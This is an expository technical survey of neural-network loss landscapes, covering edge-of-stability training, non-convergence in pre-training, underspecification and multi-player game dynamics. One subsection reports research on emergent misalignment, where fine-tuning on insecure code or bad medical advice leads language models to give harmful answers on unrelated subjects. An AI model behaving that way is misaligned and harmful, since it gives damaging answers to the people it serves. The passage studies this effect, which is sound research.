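Nobody knows the true coefficients of large language models, so estimates of them can only be tested indirectly. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compares the estimates with how far a model can be compressed before its loss rises by a set amount. In theory, the two are related because a solution with more volume around it needs less precise weights. Among Pythia models, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, those with larger estimates tended to be harder to compress. When compression meant storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship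 was close to linear over much of training.

Other work uses the estimates to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to generalise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats this as a move between basins that differ in degeneracy. The estimates can be delicate even in small networks. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the sampler needed tuning to stay numerically stable. For one small grokked network, *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports estimates of 157 ± 57 for the whole model and 147 ± 2 for a single block. The estimate for one inactive unit was negative, which is impossible for the exact coefficient at a minimum. Settings calibrated on another network did not carry over to this one. Such estimates are better suited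 to tracking changes within one model than to comparing models.

### Paths between solutions

Two solutions may look separate only because we compare them along a straight line. The loss is 0.16 at the midpoint between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but the hyperbola connects these two points at zero loss. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), however, lie on separate branches, so any path between them must cross a = 0, where the loss is ½.

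A second unit removes this barrier. Let the first unit's incoming and outgoing weights both equal cos θ, and the second unit's both equal sin θ. The output is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every θ, so the loss stays at zero. As θ goes from 0° to 180°, the first unit moves from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), while the second starts and ends at (0, 0).

The same trick connects the permuted copies of a ReLU student that has one more unit than its teacher. The idle unit can gradually replace unit 1. Unit 1 is then idle and can replace unit 2, and unit 2 can then replace the unit that was idle at first. This swaps units 1 and 2 without raising the loss, and repeating such swaps reaches every permutation.

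Liu and colleagues cite a proof that in sufficiently over-parameterised networks, a path along which the loss never rises connects every local minimum to a global one. This rules out strict local minima that are not global, since the loss rises at first along every path out of a strict minimum. The proof does not show that gradient descent follows such a path, because the gradient is zero at a local minimum even if a level path leads away from it. Practical methods also exist for constructing low-loss curves between networks, and *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) describes work that connects several high-performing networks in this way. The existence of such curves is known as mode connectivity.

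### Losses that fall towards infinity

The solutions we want may also not be local minima. With logistic loss, once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its output weights always lowers the loss, so no such point is a local minimum. The same is true of the convex problem with separable data. In both cases the loss approaches its lowest possible value as the weights grow, but some other losses level off at a poor value.

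Josz and Li (2023), in *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity*, give a small matrix completion problem with this defect:

f = (x₁y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₂ − 1)².

Every local minimum is global, with value 0, and all other critical points are strict saddles, so the landscape is benign. Yet three of ten gradient descent runs, each from a random starting point, moved further and further out without approaching a solution.

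In the region where x₂ is positive and y₁ is negative, the middle term is greater than 1, so f is too. A path out of the region must cross x₂ = 0 or y₁ = 0, where two of the terms equal 1, so f is at least 2. Gradient flow that starts in the region with f below 2 therefore never leaves. For example, it can start at (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) = (−2, ½, −½, 2), where f is 1.56. The region contains no critical points, so the flow cannot converge and the weights grow without limit. The theorem about avoiding strict saddles does not help, since it only covers runs that converge.

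Josz and Li prove that this cannot happen if all gradient flow paths stay bounded, the function has no spurious local minima, and it meets mild technical conditions. Their result covers deep linear networks and matrix sensing problems with restricted isometry.

A penalty on the weights keeps every path bounded, but it can also create a spurious local minimum. If we add 0.005 times the sum of the squared weights to f, the total at the starting point above is about 1.61, still below the value of at least 2 on the region's boundary. The penalised function must therefore have a local minimum inside the region, with a value above 1. This minimum is spurious because the function's value at (1, 1, 1, 1) is only 0.02. The example agrees with Christof's general result that penalising the size of the parameters does not always remove spurious minima.

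## Where training stops and which solution it selects

Even without strict minima, training could end at a local minimum on a flat set. If the loss is smooth, the gradient there is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Researchers who measure both in large networks usually find that at least one of these conditions fails.

### Sharpness rises to the stability threshold

Gradient descent with step size η is unstable near a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, by the linear calculation given earlier. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set. As long as the sharpness was below 2/η, it almost always kept rising, which they call progressive sharpening. It then stayed at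 2/η or slightly above, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability.

Cohen and colleagues trained one network with two hidden layers of 200 units to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At a step size of η = 0.01, the sharpness threshold 2/η is 200. Once the sharpness reached it, the weights began to swing back and forth along the Hessian's top eigenvector, further at each step, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss then came back down and kept falling. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had settled. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

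The sharpness of one convolutional network rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 when it was trained with steps small enough to follow gradient flow. Staying stable at that peak requires a step size below 0.0009, which makes training far too slow in practice. Sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, the extension of logistic loss to several classes, sharpness usually drops at the end of training because the loss is less curved where the network classifies by a wide margin. Cohen and colleagues could not explain why progressive sharpening happens.

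### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

The loss f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² from the previous section helps explain why such runs do not diverge. Write e = ab − 1 for the error. A gradient step replaces a by a − ηbe and b by b − ηae, and therefore multiplies a² − b² by

1 − η²e².

As long as η|e| is below 1, each step with a non-zero error brings the two weights closer in size. On the hyperbola of exact fits, the sharpness is a² + b², so it is lower when the weights are closer in size.

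With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4. Suppose gradient descent starts at (2, 0.51), next to the exact fit (2, 0.5), whose sharpness is 4.25. The error alternates in sign and grows from 0.02 to about 0.2 within 25 steps, which raises the loss about a hundredfold. By then the weights have moved towards a flatter part of the hyperbola, and the error begins to shrink. The run converges to about (1.86, 0.54), where the sharpness is 3.76. Gradient flow from the same start preserves a² − b² and stops very close to (2, 0.5).

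The final sharpness in this example is well below 4. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that such gaps are common in matrix factorisation. They construct a simple function on which the final sharpness is just below 2/η, as it is in neural networks.

The same mechanism works for general losses. Suppose the weights oscillate around an average position w̄ along the top eigenvector u, and are currently at distance x from it. If S is the sharpness, then

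∇f(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇f(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The middle term changes sign with x and averages out. The last term does not, so oscillating has the side effect of a small gradient step on the sharpness itself. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turn this into an equation for the smoothed path, which they call the central flow. When one eigenvalue is at the threshold, the equation is

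dw/dt = −η(∇f + ½σ²∇S), with σ² = −2∇S·∇f/‖∇S‖².

Here σ² is the average of x². Requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η determines its value, because the effect of the oscillations must then exactly cancel progressive sharpening. Substituting this value shows that the central flow moves along −∇f with the component along ∇S removed.

On an image classifier trained with η = 0.01, the central flow stayed close to the actual training path, while ordinary gradient flow moved away from that path after the sharpness reached 200. The loss along the central flow falls steadily even when the measured loss jumps. The derivation of the central flow is informal and covers only full-batch training.

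The central flow stops wherever the gradient is zero. It also stops where −∇f points directly towards higher sharpness, because the flow removes that component and nothing is left. Such a point resembles a minimum on the boundary of the set of points with sharpness at most 2/η, where the gradient need not be zero. This set changes with the step size η.

### A loss that settles while the weights keep moving

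In practice, training usually estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained the image classifier ResNet-101 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection than CIFAR-10. They divided the step size by ten every 30 passes through the data. Between these cuts, the loss levelled off, but the length of the full gradient stayed roughly the same instead of approaching zero.

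They then tested some obvious explanations. Training for longer did not help: with a constant step size of 0.01, they saw no clear progress after about 50 passes, and after 300 the gradient still had not shrunk. Smaller steps led to larger gradients. Kinks in the activation function were not the cause either, because Transformer-XL, a language model without them, behaved the same way. On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient could go to zero. The effect therefore seems specific to harder tasks, where the network does not completely fit its training data.

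A loss can settle in this way even in the untilted double well, where gradient descent with step size 0.26 alternates between 0.887 and 1.084. The loss averaged over two steps is then constant at about 0.038, but the slope at both points has magnitude 0.76. The run spends half its steps at each point. Zhang and colleagues call a distribution over weights an invariant measure if one more training step leaves it unchanged. They prove that the distribution of the weights over a long run approaches such a measure approximately, so the average loss stops changing, but the theorem does not bound its final value.

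Classical results on generalisation often assume that the weights converge. *On the Generalization of Learning Algorithms That Do Not Converge* (Chandramoorthy et al., 2022) instead relates generalisation to the stability of an algorithm's long-run behaviour. It reports that networks that "train stably generalize better".

### The end of language-model pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. It usually stops at the end of a planned schedule, whether or not the weights have reached a minimum.

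In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 saved states from over 100 pre-training runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. They found negative curvature throughout pre-training, so the weights were not at a local minimum. After the warm-up phase, in which the step size rises from near zero, the negative curvature was at most a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. They call this state, in which negative curvature is present but comparatively weak, the edge of convexity.

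The Hessian of a single batch can exaggerate negative curvature. For example, if two batches have Hessians diag(1, −1) and diag(−1, 1), each Hessian has an eigenvalue of −1, but the average of the two is zero. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate the smallest eigenvalue of the averaged Hessian. They also rescale the coordinates to match the optimiser, AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. This rescaling changes the sizes of the eigenvalues but not the number of negative ones.

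Since the Hessian varies from batch to batch, 2/η is no longer the exact stability limit. To find the limit, Cai and colleagues replaced the loss near a saved state with its quadratic approximation, added just enough curvature to cancel the negative part, and simulated training with various step sizes. At many of the states, the simulation stayed bounded at the actual step size but diverged at a slightly larger one. This edge of stability disappeared when batches were small or the step size had dropped far enough, but the edge of convexity remained common in all these settings. So a run whose step size has decayed may have left the edge of stability without being at a minimum.

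Part of this account changes under Muon, an optimiser that replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but with every non-zero singular value set to approximately 1. For ordinary gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic, a step with ηλ = 2 leaves the loss unchanged, and the next step exactly reverses the first. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that these two events need not occur together under a version of Muon without momentum. In language models with up to a billion parameters, a measure of sharpness adapted to Muon still levelled off, but successive updates were far from reversing each other, so the image of weights bouncing between two walls of a valley does not fit Muon well.

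Hessian eigenvalues take too much compute to calculate for larger models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) instead uses critical sharpness, defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest step size along the next update direction at which the loss would rise. Finding η_c takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. A different proxy, in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), closely followed the true top eigenvalue through the pre-training of a model with 14 million parameters.

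Kalra and colleagues applied their measure, critical sharpness, to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After an early drop, it rose for the rest of pre-training and through the next training stage, so the local curvature was still changing when pre-training ended. The cosine schedule would have reduced the step size to a tenth of its peak after 5 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped it at 4 trillion. By the cosine formula, the step size was then still about 19% of its peak.

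A flat loss curve is weak evidence of a minimum even when the schedule has run its course. Take the quadratic ½λx², and suppose that a gradient estimated from B examples has random error of variance v/B. The variance V of x then settles where

V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²v/B,

and the average loss, λV/2, settles at

ηv/(2B(2 − ηλ)).

The minimum value is zero, so this plateau comes entirely from the step size and the noise. With λ = v = B = 1 and η = 0.1, the plateau is at 0.026. Dividing the step size by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or doing both by a factor of 4 lowers it to about 0.0016.

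Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tried these three changes on language models after 10 billion tokens and obtained nearly identical loss curves. Dividing the step size by only 4 gave a noticeably different curve. They also trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters on small batches, quadrupling the batch size whenever progress slowed. The loss fell further each time, so the models could still improve when progress had slowed.

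*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) also accepts that a pre-trained model is not at a strict local minimum and that moving in some directions would still lower the loss. It points out that the model's abilities can be stable anyway, because the loss can change without changing the model's answers. For example, if the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the log loss falls from 0.22 to 0.11, but the most likely answer stays the same.

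### Equal losses, different behaviour

The earlier regression with two identical features shows how solutions with equal losses can disagree. Suppose the second sensor later fails, so the input is (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). The model with weights (2, 0) then predicts 2, the one with weights (0, 2) predicts 0, and the one that gradient descent reaches from (0, 0) predicts 1. All three models would still have equal losses on any additional data with identical columns, so collecting more of it would not help to choose between them.

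*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports such disagreement in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained model, 100 times (that is, trained it further on a smaller dataset) to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final classification layer and in the order of the examples. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. To test whether the models relied on shared words, the researchers used pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither implies the other. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The researchers suggest that the loss has many local minima that are equally attractive to the network, but their experiment compares behaviour and does not establish that any run ended at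 a minimum.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In one test, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed much more on some kinds of corruption, such as pixelation. The researchers found similar problems in medical imaging and language processing.

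*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja et al., 2022) connected these differences to the shape of the loss. It measured the loss along the straight line between the weights of pairs of fine-tuned text classifiers. The loss stayed low between models within certain groups but rose between models from different groups. On diagnostic sentences, one group mostly ignored word order, and another relied on simple rules about syntax. A curved path of low loss may still connect the groups, so they need not be separate local minima.

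### Narrow and general misalignment

More recently, researchers have studied a larger difference in behaviour between solutions. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A model that misbehaved only on the narrow subject would also fit the training data, so the question is why training selects the general solution.

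In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice and added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. This produced a narrow solution: the model gave bad medical advice but remained well behaved elsewhere. The generally misaligned solution reached a lower training loss for a weight change of the same size, and its loss rose less when they perturbed the weights at random. These differences give a reason to expect plain fine-tuning to find the general solution, even though the narrow one exists. But they do not show that either solution is a local minimum, since a loss can rise on average under random perturbations and still fall in a few directions.

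The general solution also appears much the same across models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to very small changes in nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, to make them easier to analyse. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to misaligned behaviour, and removing it also suppressed such behaviour in models fine-tuned on other harmful data.

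Changing the training schedule alone has not so far produced the narrow solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tests 29 step-size schedules on one model and one subject. None achieved a similar or lower training loss together with better behaviour on other subjects. This small search suggests that the link between fitting the harmful data and misbehaving elsewhere does not depend on one unlucky schedule.

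*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure and when the prompts leave more room for a coherent harmful answer.

### What determines the choice

The starting point is the simplest explanation for why training selects one solution over another. In the regression with two identical features, it completely determines the result. When a language model is fine-tuned, the starting point includes everything the model learned in pre-training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests its influence with artificial tasks that have a normal and a misaligned version. The experimenters varied the share of misaligned data in pre-training from 32.5% to 100%, trained every model to behave normally, and then fine-tuned each one for eight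 steps on the misaligned version of one task in one domain.

As the share of misaligned pre-training data increased, the ratio of misalignment in other domains to misalignment in the fine-tuned domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 for a hard task but changed little for an easy one. The researchers suggest that a hard behaviour can spread to other domains only if pre-training has already built the internal representations for it.

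How far a model moves from its starting point also affects which abilities it keeps. Kalra and colleagues continued training OLMo-2 7B for a billion tokens on mixtures of web text and mathematics. Mathematics test scores rose most with little web text and large steps, which took the model out of the region where its pre-training loss was low. General-knowledge test scores were best when the model stayed inside that region. In their runs, a mixture with about 60% web text was a good compromise between the two scores.

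But the starting point cannot fully explain which solution training selects. The 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues began from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the small final layer and the order of the examples.

That leaves room for the step size and the noise. In the hyperbola example, raising the step size moves the run to a flatter solution. For noisy training, Zhou and colleagues analyse an idealised model with several minima w_i, which have losses f(w_i) and Hessians H_i. If training continues long enough to reach its long-run distribution, the probability of being near minimum i is proportional to

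exp(−f(w_i)/τ)/√(det H_i),

where τ is proportional to η/B. Lower losses and smaller curvatures both raise the probability, and the noise level τ determines which matters more. Suppose that, with a single parameter, one minimum has loss 0 and curvature 100, while another has loss 0.1 and curvature 1:

| Noise level τ | Probability of the deep, narrow minimum | Probability of the shallow, wide minimum |
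|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| 0.043 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 79% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

This formula relies on strong assumptions. It requires infinitesimal steps, noise of a particular shape, enough time to cross the barriers between minima, and minima that are all non-degenerate. In over-parameterised networks, the Hessian at a minimum usually has zero eigenvalues, so its determinant is zero and the formula does not apply.

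Zhou and colleagues' experiments agree with its general prediction. After 20,480 steps, language models trained with small batches had wider basins but higher losses than those trained with large batches. But all runs had the same number of steps, and the largest batches contained 16 times as many tokens as the smallest, so part of the difference in loss may come from training on more text. The experiments also provide little evidence about how differently the models behave, since sharp and flat solutions can make identical predictions.

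Another proposal is that training favours flat solutions and that these generalise better. Rescaling already shows that sharpness alone cannot determine generalisation, and there is also direct evidence from language models. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that seeks weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) reports that, on a model with 23.9 million parameters, ordinary SAM reached the smallest top Hessian eigenvalue of any method tested but did worse than AdamW on validation data. A modified version of SAM had lower curvature than AdamW and also generalised better. So lower curvature can accompany better generalisation, but it matters how a method lowers it. Cohen and colleagues (2021) did not claim that the sharpness they tracked affects generalisation.

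Parameter norm is the remaining candidate. Gradient descent favours a small norm on separable data, where the direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin separator. Turner and colleagues' finding fits the same pattern, because the general solution achieves a lower loss at the same norm. The smallest norm that can produce a given set of predictions is a property of those predictions, whereas sharpness depends on the particular weights that produce them. For the linear unit, for instance, the output cx requires a squared norm of at least 2|c|.

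Training does not always select a solution with a small norm, though. In the problem with identical features, starting from (3, 0) leads to (2.5, −0.5), although (1, 1) fits equally well and has a much smaller norm. Norm and flatness are also hard to separate in experiments. In the hyperbola example, the sharpness at an exact fit equals the squared norm, so one cannot change without the other. Separating the two explanations requires varying the curvature while holding the norm fixed, or the reverse.

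### What a low training loss certifies

A low training loss limits the errors on the training examples. Any example whose correct label has probability ½ or less has a log loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average log loss is 0.01, such examples make up at most 1.4% of the training set. This holds whether or not the weights are at a minimum.

A low training loss does not show that a model will be accurate on new inputs, because a large enough network can memorise its training examples. We need to test the model on fresh examples. If we test a finished model on 10,000 of them, drawn independently from one source, then with probability at least 95% the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the model's true accuracy on that source. This bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality and does not depend on the loss or its curvature.

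An average over one source can hide failures on rare inputs. A model with 99% accuracy may be wrong on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the inputs. For inputs that the source never produces, neither the training loss nor the test guarantees anything without further assumptions, as the failed sensor shows. The models of McCoy and colleagues would all have passed the same ordinary test, and how much they differed became clear only on sentences chosen to expose the shortcut.

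A lower pre-training loss also does not guarantee a better starting point for further training. Reducing the step size at the end of pre-training normally lowers the loss, as it did in the runs of Zhou and colleagues. But *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models do better after fine-tuning when they are pre-trained without this reduction.

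## When learners minimise different losses

Gradient flow on a single objective can only lower its value. Some training has no single objective for all the learners. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network produces artificial samples, such as images, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. A change that lowers the discriminator's loss usually raises the generator's. Losses conflict in the same way when agents learn by playing against each other.

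Suppose that player 1 controls x and has loss L₁(x, y), while player 2 controls y and has loss L₂(x, y). If both follow their own gradients, the joint gradient flow is

dx/dt = −∂L₁/∂x, dy/dt = −∂L₂/∂y.

A critical point is now a point where ∂L₁/∂x and ∂L₂/∂y are both zero. The matrix H of first derivatives of this pair replaces the Hessian. With two different losses, H need not be symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex. Near a critical point, an eigenvalue's positive real part makes a displacement shrink, a negative real part makes it grow, and a nonzero imaginary part makes it rotate.

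### A strict equilibrium that both players leave

At a local Nash equilibrium, each player's parameters are a local minimum of its own loss when the other player's parameters are fixed. The equilibrium is strict if each of these minima is strict. With only one player, this is the definition of a strict local minimum.

Take the losses

L₁ = ½x² − 2xy and L₂ = ½y² − 2xy.

L₁ is ½x² when y is fixed at 0, and L₂ is ½y² when x is fixed at 0, so the origin is a strict Nash equilibrium. The matrix H has 1 on the diagonal and −2 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 3 along (1, −1) and −1 along (1, 1). A displacement along (1, 1) therefore grows like eᵗ, so the equilibrium is unstable.

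Both players gain by moving together to (s, s), where each has a loss of −1.5s². The definition covers only moves by one player at a time, so it does not rule out this joint improvement. Similarly, Peano's polynomial has a point that is a local minimum along every straight line through it, even though there are lower points arbitrarily close by.

In this game H is symmetric, and both players are in effect descending the same function, ½x² + ½y² − 2xy, which has a strict saddle at the origin. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) calls such games potential games. If we add x⁴/4 to L₁ and y⁴/4 to L₂, the origin remains a strict Nash equilibrium, but almost every trajectory converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where both losses are −1.25.

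### Rotation and the step size

In a zero-sum game, L₂ = −L₁, so player 1 minimises a function f and player 2 maximises it. Take

f(x, y) = xy + (ε/2)(x² − y²), with ε > 0.

The origin is again a strict Nash equilibrium. The flow is dx/dt = −εx − y and dy/dt = x − εy, and the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

d(x² + y²)/dt = −2ε(x² + y²).

The two xy terms cancel, so trajectories spiral inwards and their distance from the origin shrinks like e^(−εt). In the first game the corresponding terms add up, which makes its equilibrium unstable. The cancellation works in every zero-sum game. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) states the general result that a local Nash equilibrium is stable under this flow if each player's own curvature is positive in every direction.

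Finite steps are less forgiving, because a straight step along a curved path lands outside it. One step of size η multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηε)² + η², which is below 1 only if

η < 2ε/(1 + ε²).

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) derives the general condition that η < 2a/(a² + b²) for every eigenvalue a + ib of H. When b = 0, this reduces to the familiar threshold 2/a.

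| ε | Step-size limit if only one player moves | Limit if both move | Steps to shrink the distance a thousandfold, at the best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.198 | 1,389 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.020 | about 138,000 |

Lower curvature allows larger steps with a single loss, but here it forces smaller ones because only the curvature counteracts the rotation.

At ε = 0 the game is f = xy, and no step size gives convergence. The flow circles the origin forever, and each step of size η multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²). *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics* (Holding and Lestas, 2017) shows that when a function is convex in one player's variables and concave in the other's, the flow never moves farther from an equilibrium, and it converges if the convexity or the concavity is strict. Otherwise the flow may oscillate, and then arbitrarily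 small random disturbances can make its variance grow without bound.

Players can add the missing damping by anticipating each other's moves. In a method called LookAhead, each player computes its gradient using the other's predicted position after one more step. On xy with step size α, player 1 uses y + αx instead of y, and player 2 uses −x + αy instead of −x. These are the gradients of the damped game with ε = α, so LookAhead converges on xy for every step size below 1.

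Anticipating the other player's moves can also make the outcome worse. A method called LOLA also accounts for how a player's move will change the other's next step. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues test it on the losses (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Every point with x + y = 1 is critical, and the two losses there sum to 0. With a step size of 0.1, LOLA instead settles at x + y = 4/3, where the losses sum to about 0.89.

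### Local Nash, local minimax and stable fixed points

The first game is a reason to require more than a Nash equilibrium. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues propose the stable fixed point, a critical point where H is invertible and uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every displacement u. To first order, the flow then never moves the players further from the point. With a single loss, such a point is a non-degenerate local minimum.

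A stable fixed point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimise x³ + xy and player 2 chooses y to minimise −xy. The origin is a stable fixed point, but player 1 can lower its loss by moving slightly left while y stays at 0. The argument for accepting such a point is that player 2 will respond by changing y, which makes player 1's gain temporary. A stable fixed point in this sense also need not attract the gradient flow. With losses xy and −xy, the origin is stable, but the flow circles it without converging.

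Jin and colleagues object to Nash equilibria for a different reason. In some games, one player moves first. In adversarial training, for instance, the first player chooses a classifier, and the second sees it and then changes the inputs to make it fail. The first player should therefore minimise the value of f after the second's best reply. In a GAN, the generator likewise moves first.

Their local version of this idea applies to zero-sum games. A point (x*, y*) is local minimax if y* is a local maximum of f(x*, y) and, for every small enough radius ρ, x* is a local minimum of

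the maximum of f(x, y) over all y within ρ of y*.

When x and y are single numbers, a critical point satisfies this if

f_yy < 0 and f_xx − f_xy²/f_yy > 0,

where the subscripts denote second derivatives. The second quantity is the curvature that player 1 faces once player 2 replies optimally.

For f = −x² + 5xy − y², this curvature at the origin is −2 + 25/2 = 10.5. The origin is therefore a local minimax point, even though x = 0 is a strict maximum of player 1's loss when y stays at 0. If player 1 moves to x, player 2's best reply is y = 2.5x, which raises f to 5.25x², so player 1 does not gain by moving.

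Whether the flow finds this point depends on the players' relative speeds. It converges if player 2 is faster, circles the origin if the speeds are equal, and moves away if player 2 is slower. Jin and colleagues prove that, as player 2's relative speed grows without limit, the points that attract the flow at a geometric rate are exactly the local minimax points that pass the second-derivative test, except possibly for degenerate points where player 2's own Hessian is singular. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022) find in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* that the usual gradient methods often fail at such degenerate points.

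The concepts disagree on most of these examples. The last column describes the joint flow when both players move at equal speeds.

| Losses and point | Local Nash? | Local minimax? | Stable fixed point? | Nearby flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½x² − 2xy and ½y² − 2xy, at 0 | yes, strict | not zero-sum | no | leaves |
| ±[xy + (ε/2)(x² − y²)], at 0 | yes, strict | yes | yes | spirals in |
| ±xy, at 0 | yes, not strict | yes | yes | circles |
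| ±(−x² + 5xy − y²), at 0 | no | yes | no | circles |
| x³ + xy and −xy, at 0 | no | not zero-sum | yes | circles |
| ±sin(x + y), at x + y = π/2 | no | yes | no | drifts away |

The game in the last row, sin(x + y), has neither a local Nash equilibrium nor a stable fixed point. At every critical point, the curvatures in x and y are equal, so one player is at a maximum of its own loss, which rules out a local Nash equilibrium. H is never invertible, which rules out a stable fixed point. The points with x + y = π/2 are local minimax because player 2 can cancel any small move by player 1 and restore the value 1.

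Local minimax points can also fail to exist. Jin and colleagues give the example y² − 2xy, which player 1 minimises over x and player 2 maximises over y, with both variables between −1 and 1. The function is convex in y, so player 2 can be at a local maximum only at y = 1 or y = −1. When y is near 1, player 1 gains by increasing x. But once x reaches 1, the function is (y − 1)² − 1, and y = 1 is player 2's worst choice. Similarly, when y is near −1, player 1 gains by decreasing x, and once x reaches −1, y = −1 is player 2's worst choice.

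With one loss, every global minimum is also a local minimum, but when players minimise different losses, even a global solution may fail the local test. For 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π, player 2 has two equally good replies to x = 0, at y = π and y = −π. Moving x in either direction makes one of these replies better for player 2, so x = 0 is player 1's best choice. At y = −π the slope in x is −0.2π, so the global solution is not a critical point.

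### A game whose only critical point is a maximum

Choosing a better definition cannot help if a game has no suitable point. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructs such a game:

L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + g and L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − g,

where g = xy + ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)].

Both losses are analytic and go to infinity as the parameters do, in any direction. A single loss with these properties always has a global minimum, but this game's only critical point is a strict maximum at the origin, where the eigenvalues of H are −1 ± i. Letcher calls a critical point a strict maximum if uᵀHu is negative for every non-zero u, which implies that each player is at a strict maximum of its own loss.

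Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only at critical points and, with suitable settings, almost never converges to a strict maximum. In this game, a reasonable algorithm must either send both losses to infinity or keep moving without settling. So no reasonable algorithm can guarantee convergence in all games of this kind, however it uses gradients, second derivatives or past positions.

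A simpler zero-sum game from the same paper shows how the cycling arises:

f = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

Its only critical point is also a strict maximum at the origin. Under the joint flow, the xy terms cancel again, and the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴).

This is positive at every distance between 0 and 1 and negative at every distance above √2. Every trajectory that starts away from the origin therefore ends up in or approaches the ring between these distances. The ring contains no critical point, so the trajectory goes round forever. Letcher proves that several methods designed to prevent cycling, including LookAhead and LOLA, also almost surely fail to converge on this game when their steps are small.

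Learners can still fail to converge when a strict minimum exists. Letcher modifies the first game inside a small disc around the origin. The change turns the maximum into a strict minimum, which is also a strict Nash equilibrium, and adds no other critical points. The dynamics outside the disc stay the same. For any bounded, continuous distribution of starting points, shrinking the disc makes the probability of reaching the minimum arbitrarily small. By contrast, with a single smooth loss that goes to infinity in every direction, gradient flow would reach a lone critical point from any starting point.

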